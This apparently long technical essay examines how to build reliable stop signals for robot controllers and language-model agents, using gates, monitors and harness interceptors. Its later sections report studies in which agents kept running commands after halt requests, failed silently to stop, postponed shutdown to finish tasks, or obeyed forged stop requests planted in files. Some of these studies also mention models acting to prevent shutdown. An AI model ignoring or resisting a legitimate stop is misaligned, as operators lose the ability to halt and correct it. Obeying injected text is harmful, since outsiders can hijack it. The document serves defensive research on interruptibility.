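Whether the half-cheetah has this delay depends on whether the inhibitor acts before or after the forces are held. Tjoa and Guan introduced the hold in stage 3, before they added an inhibitor, and don't mention an exception for stop commands. Their code is public, but their description doesn't settle whether the delay exists. The figures above are therefore inferred from the design, and nobody has reported measuring them.

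A simple fix would be for the program to check the inhibitor at every step and drop the held forces as soon as the inhibitor turns on. The hold gives each leg time to complete its swing, which isn't necessary for stopping. Any controller that makes decisions less often than its motors act has the same problem, so before attributing a slow stop to the network, a designer should check how long a command can wait until the program reads it.

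### The checking module

Tjoa and Guan attached a second part to the network, which they call the "prefrontal cortex" after the brain region they associate with internal goals and decisions. Its two outputs, True and False, score whether the agent's latest action was correct. For the half-cheetah, True is meant to be high when the actuators are active and the inhibitor, iN, is not. False should be high when the agent tries to move while iN is on.

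This module doesn't stop the half-cheetah. The first part of the network produces the halt, and it can do so before any training. The True and False outputs are there so that an algorithm can adjust the weights afterwards, by making the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CEL}(z, \text{argmax}(z))$$

Here $z$ is the pair [True, False], and argmax picks whichever of the two is larger. CEL is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a network's outputs are from a target answer. In PyTorch, the software library that they used, it first converts the outputs into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

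$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}} + e^{z_{\text{False}}}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln p_{\text{target}}$$

The method is called "self reward design" because the network supplies its own target, which would normally come from outside, for example from a person who has labelled the correct answer. The method gives no points for distance and doesn't sum future rewards, but a score still shapes the behaviour, so the untrained half-cheetah is the better example of a reward-free stop.

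This loss seems to have a problem. Suppose the half-cheetah moves while the inhibitor is on, and the module correctly flags this with $z = [0.2, 0.8]$. The larger output is False, so False becomes the target. The probabilities are 0.354 for True and 0.646 for False, and the loss is 0.44. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is $[0.354, -0.354]$, and training moves the outputs the opposite way. The table compares the result of one step of size 1, applied directly to the outputs, with the result if the target were always True.

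| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After a step with the printed loss | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| After a step with True as the fixed target | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The printed loss falls as the checking module's False output rises, so training would increase False. If the module's weights stay fixed, False can rise only through more activity in the actuators, because the operator sets the inhibitor. Training would then encourage the half-cheetah to move when told to stop. If the module's weights can change as well, False might rise without any change in the motion, in which case training would not help the half-cheetah stop.

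Tjoa and Guan don't report this problem. It follows from their printed formula, but their program may compute something slightly different. They describe False as "penalizing motion when the inhibitor is active", so their intention is clear enough.

The formula looks better if $z$ covers several decisions. The fish experiment adds up the True and False outputs over eight iterations before computing the loss. The paper says the half-cheetah's loss works "as before" but gives no number, so it may do the same. For example, six decisions of ordinary running at $[0.8, 0.2]$ and two of forbidden movement at $[0.2, 0.8]$ sum to $[5.2, 2.8]$, so the target is True. Training then pushes False down, which discourages movement under the signal, as intended.

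But the effect depends on how long the command lasts. With five forbidden movements and three permitted ones, the sum is $[3.4, 4.6]$ and the target flips to False. An agent would therefore learn to obey short commands it had ignored, but to ignore long ones even more. Long halts are often the important ones, so this is a strange property for a stop signal.

This kind of loss strengthens whatever judgement the network already favours, so it works when that judgement is mostly True. In the fish example, the hand-set design already kept the fish alive, but the fish sometimes moved on when it should have eaten. After 12,000 training iterations, it ate whenever food was available and had more energy on average. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their method needs an initial design that "work[s] to an extent". For a stop signal, though, correction matters most on the steps where the design has failed.

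Making True the permanent target would avoid all of this. Tjoa and Guan already do something similar in their grid-navigation task, where the loss compares each plan with a fixed ideal score of 1. Training in that task usually raised the robot's accuracy but sometimes ruined it.

They also recommend testing the checking module to ensure that it works as designed. For the half-cheetah, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but only because each output has a stated meaning. Nobody could have found the same flaw by reading a network of a million trained weights. The best argument for wiring a stop by hand is probably that an engineer can follow the path from the inhibitor to the joints and see what might interrupt it.

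People may not do this reliably. In another of the paper's examples, a simulated fish auction, Tjoa and Guan rely on human inspectors to read the bidders' networks and reject harmful ones, but they didn't test the inspectors. The simulation starts with sound networks, as if the inspection had succeeded, and in a second run half the bidders sabotage the auction, as if it had failed.

### What the stop test found

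In the test, Tjoa and Guan sent the half-cheetah a stop instruction at regular intervals. They repeated the run with small random differences at the start and plotted the average horizontal position over time as a separate curve for each backswing magnitude, with a shaded band for the variation between runs. They present the plots as the result and don't describe how often or how completely the half-cheetah stopped.

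They made one set of plots with the hand-set weights and another after training, and they call the effect of training "not immediately clear". They think training might have made the half-cheetah more stable at lower backswing magnitudes.

Even that is uncertain, because Tjoa and Guan are inconsistent about which row of plots shows the trained half-cheetah. In the main text, they first say that the plots of ordinary running show the untrained half-cheetah in the top row and the trained one in the bottom row. A few sentences later, they say the benefit of training is easier to see in the top row of the stop test. In the appendix, they put the untrained half-cheetah in the bottom row for both tests.

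Two of the three passages therefore fit a trained half-cheetah in the top row, and the first description may be a slip. If it isn't, the steadier curves belong to the untrained network and training made the stop worse, as one might expect from the printed loss. The confusion also affects the experiment's value as evidence for a reward-free stop, since only one of the rows shows a stop that doesn't depend on training.

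Both rows lack the numbers needed to rely on the stop. Tjoa and Guan don't report a success rate, a latency or a count of false stops, and they don't define what counts as having stopped. The plots of running without commands are some evidence against frequent false stops, because a half-cheetah that often froze would make little progress, but averaging could easily hide brief stalls.

An average position can also hide failures. If nine half-cheetahs stand still and a tenth keeps running at 2 metres per second, the average position moves at 0.2 metres per second, which may look like a slight drift on a plot of a long run. The shaded band would widen, so a careful reader might notice a problem, but couldn't tell whether one half-cheetah was still running or several were moving slowly.

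The experiment also doesn't show that a wired stop is more reliable than a trained one, because Tjoa and Guan didn't give the same commands to a half-cheetah trained with rewards. They deliberately avoid such comparisons, which they consider a distraction from interpretability, and say they don't claim any extraordinary performance. That is reasonable for a paper about readable networks, but citing the half-cheetah as proof of a dependable stop would claim more than they do.

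The easiest weakness to overlook would be sending the stop commands at regular intervals. In the original open-loop gait, the legs repeat their movements every 50 steps. If the controller keeps roughly that rhythm and the commands come every 200 steps, each one reaches the half-cheetah at about the same point in its stride. Each also arrives at the same point between two updates of the forces, so the wait for the next update is always the same. A hundred such commands would all test the same situation. If the feet were on the ground and an update was about to happen each time, the stop could look perfect and still fail in mid-swing. The same number of commands sent at random times would cover the whole stride.

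## Choosing where the signal acts

Tjoa and Guan could wire a stop into their half-cheetah because they had set every connection by hand. Most controllers are trained, and nobody can interpret their weights, so the designer has to choose where to attach the signal between the observations and the motors. The signal can be an extra input that the policy is trained to respond to, a stimulus to units inside the finished network, an inhibitor that subtracts from the motor commands, or a gate that replaces them. A stop that acts closer to the motors depends less on what the policy has learned, but it also makes less use of the policy's skill at controlling the body.

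### An input that the policy learns to obey

The designer adds the stop signal to the policy's observations and trains the policy in episodes where the signal sometimes comes on. The policy can then learn to stop in a way that suits the body, such as shortening the stride before planting the feet, or leaning back on a downhill slope.

Training a policy to take a stop command is extra work. Li, Peng and colleagues, who propose a different method in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), point out that a policy that takes commands needs changes to its observations, reward and training process. The designer also must choose the starting situations and commands carefully. Nobody knows how a robot will respond to the stop signal in a situation where the signal never came on during training, such as climbing stairs.

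Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A stop signal for these models could be written into the instruction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compared adding a word such as "slow" to the instruction with stimulating neurons linked to slowness, and found that the added word had the weaker effect. The paper didn't test "stop", but its result is a reason to test a written stop command before trusting it.

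### Stimulating units inside a trained policy

Neuroscientists can make a monkey move by electrically stimulating parts of its motor cortex. Li and colleagues' Policy Dissection method similarly produces behaviour in a trained network by activating parts of it. The method needs no retraining and no reward for the new behaviour, so a stop signal built this way doesn't rely on reward.

They first let the agent run for five episodes and record the output of every unit, along with measurements of the body such as speed, height and turning rate. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and compute how strong each frequency is in each window. This gives a spectrogram, $\text{SG}$, for every unit $z$ and every measurement $s$. The mismatch between a unit and a measurement is the distance between their spectrograms:

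$$\text{Dis}(z, s) = \lVert \text{SG}(z) - \text{SG}(s) \rVert_2$$

The unit with the smallest average mismatch for speed becomes the "motor primitive" for speed. The idea is that a unit that controls speed should vary in the same rhythm as the speed.

A matching rhythm doesn't reveal whether the unit raises the speed or lowers it. For that, Li and colleagues measure the average phase difference $p$ between the two signals at the main frequency and compute

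$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|2p|}{\pi}$$

If the unit and the speed rise and fall together, $p$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 1, and if one rises while the other falls, $p$ is $\pi$ and $\rho$ is −1. To speed the robot up, the program overwrites the unit's output with $v = c\rho$, where $c$ sets the strength. To slow it down, the program uses $-v$. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $c = 1.5$, an output of 0.9 should speed the robot up and −0.9 should slow it. People usually find $c$ by trying several values and watching what happens.

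With this method, Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot that had only learned to move forward, crouched, jumped and did a backflip. The method also stopped a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated robot dog, slowed a two-legged walker, and made a car brake while staying in its lane. The robot dog needed a second stimulus to control its pitch, because braking hard could tip it forward over its front legs. Li and colleagues present these stops as examples and don't give a success rate or a latency for any of them.

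They trained cars on 50 simulated maps with about two other vehicles each and tested them on 20 new maps with about six, plus obstacles such as traffic cones. One policy reached its destination 75% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when a person could trigger braking and lane changes by pressing a key. Its average collision score fell from 3.37 to 0.05. When people instead took over the steering and pedals, the car succeeded 92% of the time, but they had to act in about 31 steps per episode rather than 3.

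People who drove the whole way themselves also succeeded 95% of the time, so much of the improvement probably comes from human judgement about when to brake. The figure doesn't measure how often the braking unit worked when someone pressed the key.

Li and colleagues also compared stimulation with a trained command input, though for steering rather than stopping. Both methods kept a four-legged robot on its heading about equally well, but the robot took slightly longer to respond to stimulation.

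The method has two practical problems when used for a stop signal. In the keyboard interface, a behaviour ends when the operator presses another key or after a preset time, and the unit then returns to its normal output. A stop with a preset time would run out, so it would need a latch. Participants also commented that a stop command could make the robot dog roll or flip if it was pitching forward while going down a small slope.

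### Newer work on robot arms and drones

Policy Dissection used small networks, typically two layers of 256 units for driving. The vision-language-action models that Häon and colleagues studied have billions of parameters, but their neurons are in one respect easier to interpret, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the computation that makes certain words more likely. Researchers can look up which words a neuron promotes, pick a group that promotes words like "slow", and hold the group's outputs at a chosen value.

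In simulation, Häon and colleagues found that stimulating "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than stimulating "slow" ones. In tests on a physical arm, stimulating "slow" neurons gave the smallest predicted movements of all the variants, while stimulating random neurons made little difference. To compare the variants fairly, the researchers computed every variant's actions at once but executed only those from the unmodified policy. So nobody observed how the arm would behave once it was moving slowly and the camera images changed accordingly.

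A group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and a neuron's meaning can shift between models, tasks and times. An engineer who relied on such neurons for a stop signal would have to find and test them again after every round of training.

Strong stimulation can also make an agent much worse at its task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, stimulated ten motion-related neurons to make a simulated arm move faster. At the highest fixed strength, the arm's task success fell from 71.37% to 1.8%, and it didn't reliably move faster. Its average speed rose in two of the four groups of tasks and fell in the other two, in one case from 17.5 to 11.9 centimetres per second. Stimulation meant to slow an arm down could presumably speed it up instead.

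Babu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The policy computes each action from the current observation alone, and a single observation doesn't include speed. A neuron's activity can therefore correlate with fast movement without controlling it. Standing still also spans several steps, so the same difficulty should apply to a stop.

Their remedy is a feedback controller that measures the speed at every step and adjusts the stimulation to reduce the error. This kept task success at 72.5%, but the average speed over the four groups stayed at about 14 centimetres per second, against a target of 30. On a different benchmark, a controller trained by reinforcement learning did better, raising the speed from 16.9 to 21.4 and success from 40% to 48.9%. Feedback therefore avoids the damage, but sometimes by changing the speed very little.

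*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes an experiment with a real navigation robot that comes closest to an operator's stop signal, because a person decided when to intervene. An operator watched 40 trials and stimulated the network when the robot had committed to a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop. The stimulus was meant to make the model reason before acting. The robot recovered from 59.3% of its failures. Recovering is harder than stopping, but a stop signal that failed about four times in ten would be too unreliable for emergencies.

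Research is now moving towards better task performance. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes training a classifier on a policy's internal activity and using the classifier's weights to push that activity towards the patterns of successful runs. None of these newer experiments tested whether a robot stops completely on command and stays stopped. For now, stimulation is a promising way to add a gentle stop to a policy without retraining it, but it's hard to justify as the only stop.

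### An inhibitor that subtracts from the motor commands

The signal can also act on the network's output, where nobody has to interpret any neurons. Suppose a motor receives a drive $d$ and the inhibitor subtracts 2 from it, but can't push the result below zero:

$$u = \max(0,\ d - 2)$$

The inhibitor stops the motor only when the drive is 2 or less. A drive of 1.5 gives $u = 0$, so the motor does not run, but a drive of 3 gives $u = 1$, so a third of the drive still reaches the motor. Whether the policy keeps the drive at or below 2 depends on its weights.

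Training can easily push the drive above the level the inhibitor can cancel. If the algorithm doubles the weights of the last layer, the drive rises from 1.5 to 3, and any growth of more than a third is enough to overcome the inhibitor. This can happen without any training on the signal, because a larger drive may make the robot run faster while the signal is off, so the reward for running favours larger weights. A designer who tested the stop before training would find that it worked, and might not notice that it had since failed.

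A drive can also grow during a single stop, because many controllers push harder the further they fall below their usual speed. Suppose a policy's drive is $3 - 0.75v$ at speed $v$. At 2 metres per second the drive is 1.5, so the inhibitor silences it and friction slows the robot. But below about 1.3 metres per second the drive exceeds 2 and the motor starts pushing again. The robot then keeps going at a little under that speed instead of stopping, even though its weights haven't changed.

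Multiplying the drive by a small factor avoids some of this, as does replacing it:

| Drive | Subtract 2 | Multiply by 0.05 | Replace with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Subtraction also removes weak commands first. In a running robot, these may include the small corrections that keep it upright, while the strong commands swing its legs. Partial inhibition could therefore make the robot lose its balance while its legs keep running.

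A designer can fix the additive inhibitor by limiting the drive before subtracting from it. If a function such as $\tanh$ keeps the drive below 1, subtracting 2 silences it whatever the weights are. If the designer subtracts first and applies $\tanh$ afterwards, a drive of 3 still yields 0.76, about three quarters of full power. For motors that turn both ways, the inhibitor has to shrink the size of the command in either direction, because subtracting 2 from a drive of −1.5 gives −3.5, a strong push backwards.

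In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned correction added to a finished policy's output. They used it not to stop eight simulated drones but to make them follow a given speed profile on the way to their goals. A limited correction to the rotor commands reduced the average speed error only from 0.322 to 0.269 metres per second, while the share of drones that reached their goals safely fell from 88.8% to 0.1%.

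Editing units inside the network by both multiplication and addition worked much better, with an error of 0.085 and 89.9% of drones arriving safely. With addition alone, the error was 0.129 and only 80.6% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 98.7% for the combined edits. Multiplication alone barely helped, but its factor could not go below 0.5, so it couldn't silence a unit. Das and colleagues trained the edits with a reward and give no formal safety guarantee, so their method isn't a ready-made stop signal. Their results do suggest that a small addition at the motors is a poor way to overrule a policy that is already producing other behavior.

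In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) let a user nudge a robot arm by inserting inputs into the sequence from which the model generates its movements. They describe these inputs as guiding the policy rather than overriding it, which preserves its dexterity. That makes sense for someone with limited movement who wants help reaching a cup, but a stop signal needs to override the policy.

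### A gate that replaces the action

Orseau and Armstrong's formula for interruptions becomes simpler when the signal is either fully on or fully off. Let $x_t$ be the state of the robot at step $t$, and let $s_t$ be 1 while the signal is on and 0 otherwise. The gate then executes the action

$$u_t = \begin{cases} \pi(x_t) & \text{if } s_t = 0 \\ h(x_t) & \text{if } s_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $h$ is a separate halting controller. For a car, $h$ might apply the brakes. For a language-model agent, the corresponding component is an interceptor that refuses tool calls.

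While the signal is on, the gate executes $h(x_t)$ regardless of the robot's policy, so changing the policy cannot change the action in a given state.

The result extends to the whole stop. Suppose the signal comes on at step $t_{\text{on}}$ and stays on, and the physics determines the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ h(x_t)) \quad \text{for every } t \ge t_{\text{on}}$$

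and $\pi$ doesn't appear. If two robots are in the same state when the signal comes on, they are in the same state one step later, and therefore also after two steps, and so on. Training can double every weight in the policy without making any difference to this. An additive inhibitor offers no such guarantee unless the designer limits the drive.

The proof assumes that the policy can't influence the signal, the gate or $h$, and that the gate is the last component before the motors. A later component that holds commands, as the half-cheetah's controller might, would keep applying the policy's last command after the signal comes on.

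### Where the proof stops

The state in which the stop arrives, $x_{t_{\text{on}}}$, still depends on the policy, because the policy drove the robot there. A car that brakes at $a$ metres per second squared from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $a = 5$, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, and one travelling at 20 needs 40. Suppose both cars have the same gate and brakes, and each receives the signal 15 metres from a wall. The slower car stops 5 metres short of the wall. The faster car hits it at almost 16 metres per second, even though the gate worked perfectly in both cars.

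So $h$ has to bring the robot safely to rest from every state the policy can reach. This is a much stronger requirement than working in a few test runs. Nobody can list all the states a trained policy might reach, and further training may add new ones. If the policy learns to run faster, the stop gets worse even though the gate and $h$ haven't changed.

One solution is to restrict the policy all the time, including while the signal is off. If a car's sensors see 30 metres ahead and the brakes take half a second to engage, its speed must satisfy

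$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10} \le 30$$

which means at most 15 metres per second. On a wet road where the car brakes only half as hard, it would need 52.5 metres from that speed, so the limit has to reflect the worst surface that the car is likely to meet.

Writing $h$ is harder for a legged robot, which has to keep its balance while it stops. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (Nagarjuna and Karnam, 2026), a theoretical model of animal bodies, treats halting as actively holding opposed forces in balance. A legged robot needs an $h$ that does this, and engineers may have to train it. The gate would still protect the stop from changes to the running policy, but how well the robot stops would depend on a second learned controller. Engineers can at least freeze that controller and test it on its own, from thousands of starting poses if necessary.

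### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem, in which an operating system may need to stop an untrusted program before it does something forbidden. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. In this literature, a "policy" is a rule about what a program may do.

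A monitor that watches a program's actions one by one, and halts the program just before it would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this result, which is Schneider's. Roughly, a rule is a safety property if someone could decide whether a run obeys it from that run's sequence of actions, and if an obedient run never contains a violation at any point. "Never send a file after reading the password list" is an example.

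"No command from the policy reaches the motors while the signal is on" is also a safety property, and a gate enforces it. "The robot eventually comes to rest" is not a safety property, because a monitor could never declare it broken. However long the robot has been moving, it might still stop later. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the rule is "the robot is at rest within 25 steps of the signal", a robot that is still moving at the deadline has broken it. This is another reason to put a deadline in the definition of stopping.

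Being a safety property isn't enough to make a rule enforceable, though. Halting a program reliably prevents its next action, but a moving robot keeps its momentum when its controller halts. A monitor can block motor commands but can only observe the robot sliding. It can therefore enforce the deadline rule only if it acts while there is still time to brake.

Schneider's result also explains why the gate needed a proof. The claim that the action doesn't depend on $\pi$ is about how runs with different policies compare, so no monitor could check it by watching a single run. Engineers have to prove it from how the parts connect.

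A gate can do more than halt an agent, because it can substitute its own actions. Later theoretical work showed that monitors that can suppress and insert actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties. A robot can keep moving after its controller is cut off, so the gate needs to be able to insert a braking command to stop it.

### Switching before it is too late

Runtime assurance means supervising an untrusted controller while it runs and switching to a trusted one when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, an early version of the idea, a decision module chooses between a capable but complicated controller, which does the normal work, and a simpler, verified backup. Shielding applies much the same idea to reinforcement learning. A component checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it would break a formal rule.

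The monitor can close the gap in the gate's proof. A state is recoverable if $h$ can bring the robot safely to rest from it. At every step, the monitor predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to. It allows the action if that state is recoverable and executes $h$ otherwise. A robot that starts in a recoverable state always remains in one, because the allowed actions and $h$ both lead to recoverable states. The operator can therefore press the button at any moment and the robot will stop safely, whatever the policy has learned.

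For example, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, 16 metres from a wall, and its policy makes a decision every tenth of a second. At that speed, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop. If the policy proposes to keep the same speed, the car will be 14.8 metres from the wall at the next step, so the monitor allows it. If the policy proposes to accelerate to 12.5 metres per second, the car will need 15.6 metres to stop but have slightly less than 14.8, so the monitor brakes. Even if the policy kept proposing the same speed, the monitor would start braking one step later.

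All of this depends on predicting the next state correctly. If the prediction can be wrong, the monitor needs a safety margin, and a larger margin means more false stops. A designer can compute the recoverable states with one formula for a car on a straight road, but working them out for a humanoid on rough ground may be as hard as building the controller.

To guarantee a stop, a monitor has to check the final commands an agent issues. In their speed-tracking task, Das and colleagues used a filter based on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system within a safe region. The filter adjusted the speed profile so that a drone could follow it among the obstacles. This protects against a bad request, but the learned policy generated the rotor commands afterwards, so the filter could not guarantee a stop.

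A designer could also combine the methods by first sending the signal to the policy as a trained input, so that the robot stops as smoothly as it has learned to. If the robot is still moving after half a second, the gate takes over. The combination is probably better than either method alone, but multiplying the two failure rates would overstate its safety, because the trained stop and $h$ are both most likely to fail in unusual poses.

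## Stopping a language-model agent in the middle of a task

A language-model agent acts through its harness, the program that sends the model the conversation so far, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions involved in building a harness, defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. A turn is everything between the message that starts the work and the moment the harness returns control.

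Suppose an operator asks an agent to free up space on a server. The model first requests a command that lists the largest folders. The list shows that old log files take up most of the space, so the model then requests a command to delete them. While that command is running, the operator remembers that an auditor needs the logs.

The operator could type "stop" into the conversation. A request to stop could also appear in a tool's output, which helps someone who runs the server but has no access to the harness. The third option, and the only enforced stop, is a button the operator presses to make the harness end the command and carry out no more calls.

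A written request to stop is also slow, since the model receives nothing new until the harness next calls it. If the model takes 5 seconds to reply and the command takes 20 seconds to run, a message typed just after a call has gone out waits 25 seconds for the next one. The model then needs another 5 seconds to respond, and by that time the logs are gone.

Some typed messages are delayed even longer. Joshi lists queuing for the next turn as one way to handle messages that arrive while the agent is working. In a harness that does this, a typed "stop" reaches the model only after the agent has finished. Other harnesses add the message at the next step, so anyone who plans to stop an agent by typing needs to know which kind they have.

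### A halt during a server check

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested written requests on agents that were checking a server's health. The requests used a standard notice, designed by Munirathinam, that a server can show to automated visitors, similar to the robots.txt file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. The version for running agents opens with a fixed marker line, followed by plain-English instructions to issue no further commands, report what the agent has done and return control. The standard requires the agent to stop even if its work is unfinished.

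The agent had one tool, which ran commands on the server over SSH, a common way to log in to a remote computer. Its task was to report disk use, memory, uptime, load and the busiest processes, and then write a summary. It could only read, so it could not damage the server. After the agent's first or second command, the halt arrived either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation, and its wording was the same in both places. In a control condition, no halt arrived.

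Munirathinam ran this experiment with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, five times for each combination of model, timing and channel. That gave 20 halts in tool output and 20 in the conversation, plus 20 control runs. He counted an agent as stopped if it issued no commands after the halt.

None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check. The 20 agents that received the halt in tool output didn't mention it in their final message, while the 20 that received it through the conversation all did, typically after finishing their commands and summarizing their work.

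The control runs revealed an error in the scoring. An early version counted any final message containing the word "recuse" as an acknowledgement, so it flagged one control run that had no halt to acknowledge. The test account's name contained "recuse", so the word appeared in every list of running processes. Munirathinam replaced the rule with a stricter one.

He also concedes that some agents may have been wrapping up rather than ignoring the halt. The difference hardly matters when the two remaining commands are harmless, but it would matter a great deal if they deleted files.

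The result doesn't hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the halt in the tool output after the second command, and it stopped in 16 of 20 runs. GPT-4o mini again stopped in none of 20. Gemini's output mentioned the halt in 19 runs, including at least three in which it carried on.

Munirathinam concludes that requests work better before an agent starts than while it is running. The results for the OpenAI models fit this well. When the server showed a login notice forbidding automated access, GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15. But Gemini withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 runs, fewer than the 16 in which it stopped mid-task. With samples this small, the difference could be chance, but it does not support a general rule that running agents are harder to stop.

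### Why the interceptor never failed

Munirathinam then compared requests with enforcement on a second task, which used simulated tools instead of a real server. He tested six models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. When the stop depended on the model, 28 of 120 runs stopped. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The agents carried out 195 actions after the halt.

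He then added an interceptor to the harness that scanned every tool result for the marker line and ended the loop as soon as it found it. All 120 runs stopped with no further actions.

That figure of 120 out of 120 follows from the design, for the same reason that a gate's output doesn't depend on the policy. An agent's next tool call can come only from the model's next reply, and the harness never requests that reply once the interceptor has found the marker. The runs tested whether the program worked with six real models, some of which request several tool calls at once. As Munirathinam says, they didn't measure how models behave.

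The interceptor doesn't guarantee that the agent always stops. It reads tool results, so a halt that arrives during a ten-minute command has to wait for the command to return. It also can't tell who wrote the marker. If an agent opened a copy of the published standard, with the example halt on a line of its own, the interceptor would presumably end the run. It ended none of the 60 control runs, but those contained only ordinary output. An operator who controls the harness can avoid both problems with a button that signals the harness directly.

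The study's cooperative figures warrant more caution. A single author ran it, with no more than 20 runs for most combinations, and most of the models were old by late 2026. The tasks were also short. A four-step health check can't show whether an agent that has worked for hours would be more reluctant to leave a job unfinished or would reach a natural stopping point less often.

### Newer models and forged requests

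Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a much larger scale. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to shut down and noted how the model responded. The recordings came from two collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 recordings from each source, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 requests across the seven models.

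The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the harness to check the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature matters because a "stop" message may come from the agent's operator or from a stranger who has hidden it in a file.

With the check available, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are far lower than those in Munirathinam's tests. Newer models probably obey more often, but the two studies also used different tasks and wording, and Biyani and colleagues gave the agents a designated way to stop.

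They also ran the two test collections without the signature check. In a further test on Terminal-Bench, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and database results that the agent read while working. There, stopping was the wrong response. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Ignored a real request, with check | Ignored a real request, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
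|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't verify who is asking tends to stop readily for anyone if it stops readily for its operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few real stop requests but obeyed most of the fake ones. Fable 5 resisted nearly all the fake requests but also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. It no longer ignored real requests when it could verify who was asking.

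Munirathinam's halt notices appeared in tool output, as the fake requests did, and outsiders can easily stop an agent that obeys text it finds there. GPT-4o mini tended to skip the notice, which is a failure if the server's owner wrote it but a strength if an attacker did. A stop signal should therefore use a channel separate from the data the agent reads, so that the agent can't mistake text in that data for the signal.

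The signature may not account for all of the improvement. In the runs with a check, the instructions also named a trusted operator, and every request included a reminder that the agent could verify it. Those additions may have made the requests look more official even to a model that never used the check. Some models verified a request and still didn't comply. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the harness had confirmed the signature.

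Some of those failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake. In others, the agent was trying to finish its task. For example, Kimi confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix.

The wording of the request also made a large difference. Without the check, the agents ignored 31.1% of Terminal-Bench requests that gave a nearly exhausted token budget as the reason, but only 3.1% of those that said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. (Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure and bill a model's use.) Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator who wants an agent to stop should therefore say so plainly,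 without an explanation that sounds like a deadline. The fake requests used the emergency wording, so fakes with less convincing wording might have stopped fewer agents.

Operators also can't count on an agent to say that it won't stop. In the runs without a check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent neither stopped nor formally refused or postponed.

An unfinished task can lead a model to resist shutdown as well as keep working. According to Munirathinam, Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that several frontier models sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown so they could finish their task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes part of that result to ambiguous instructions, because three models complied fully in a similar test once the instructions gave shutdown priority over the task.

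### What the harness has to stop

An agent that always agrees to stop may still leave things running. Joshi's catalogue has a card for each of 30 decisions, listing the conditions a harness should meet and the situations that tend to break them. The card on stopping covers what can go wrong when somebody presses Stop at a busy moment.

When the stop signal arrives, the agent may be running a command that may have started other programs, so the harness has to end the whole group of processes, which can leave their work incomplete. The harness also has to keep new tools from starting. If it checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start after the signal arrives but before the next check. Checking before every tool start and every request to the model prevents this.

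Many harnesses ask a person to approve risky commands. If the request stays on the screen after a stop, someone can still click "Allow" and the command will run. The harness therefore has to withdraw the request. It must also not record the withdrawal as a refusal, or the model will later read that a person rejected the command when nobody did.

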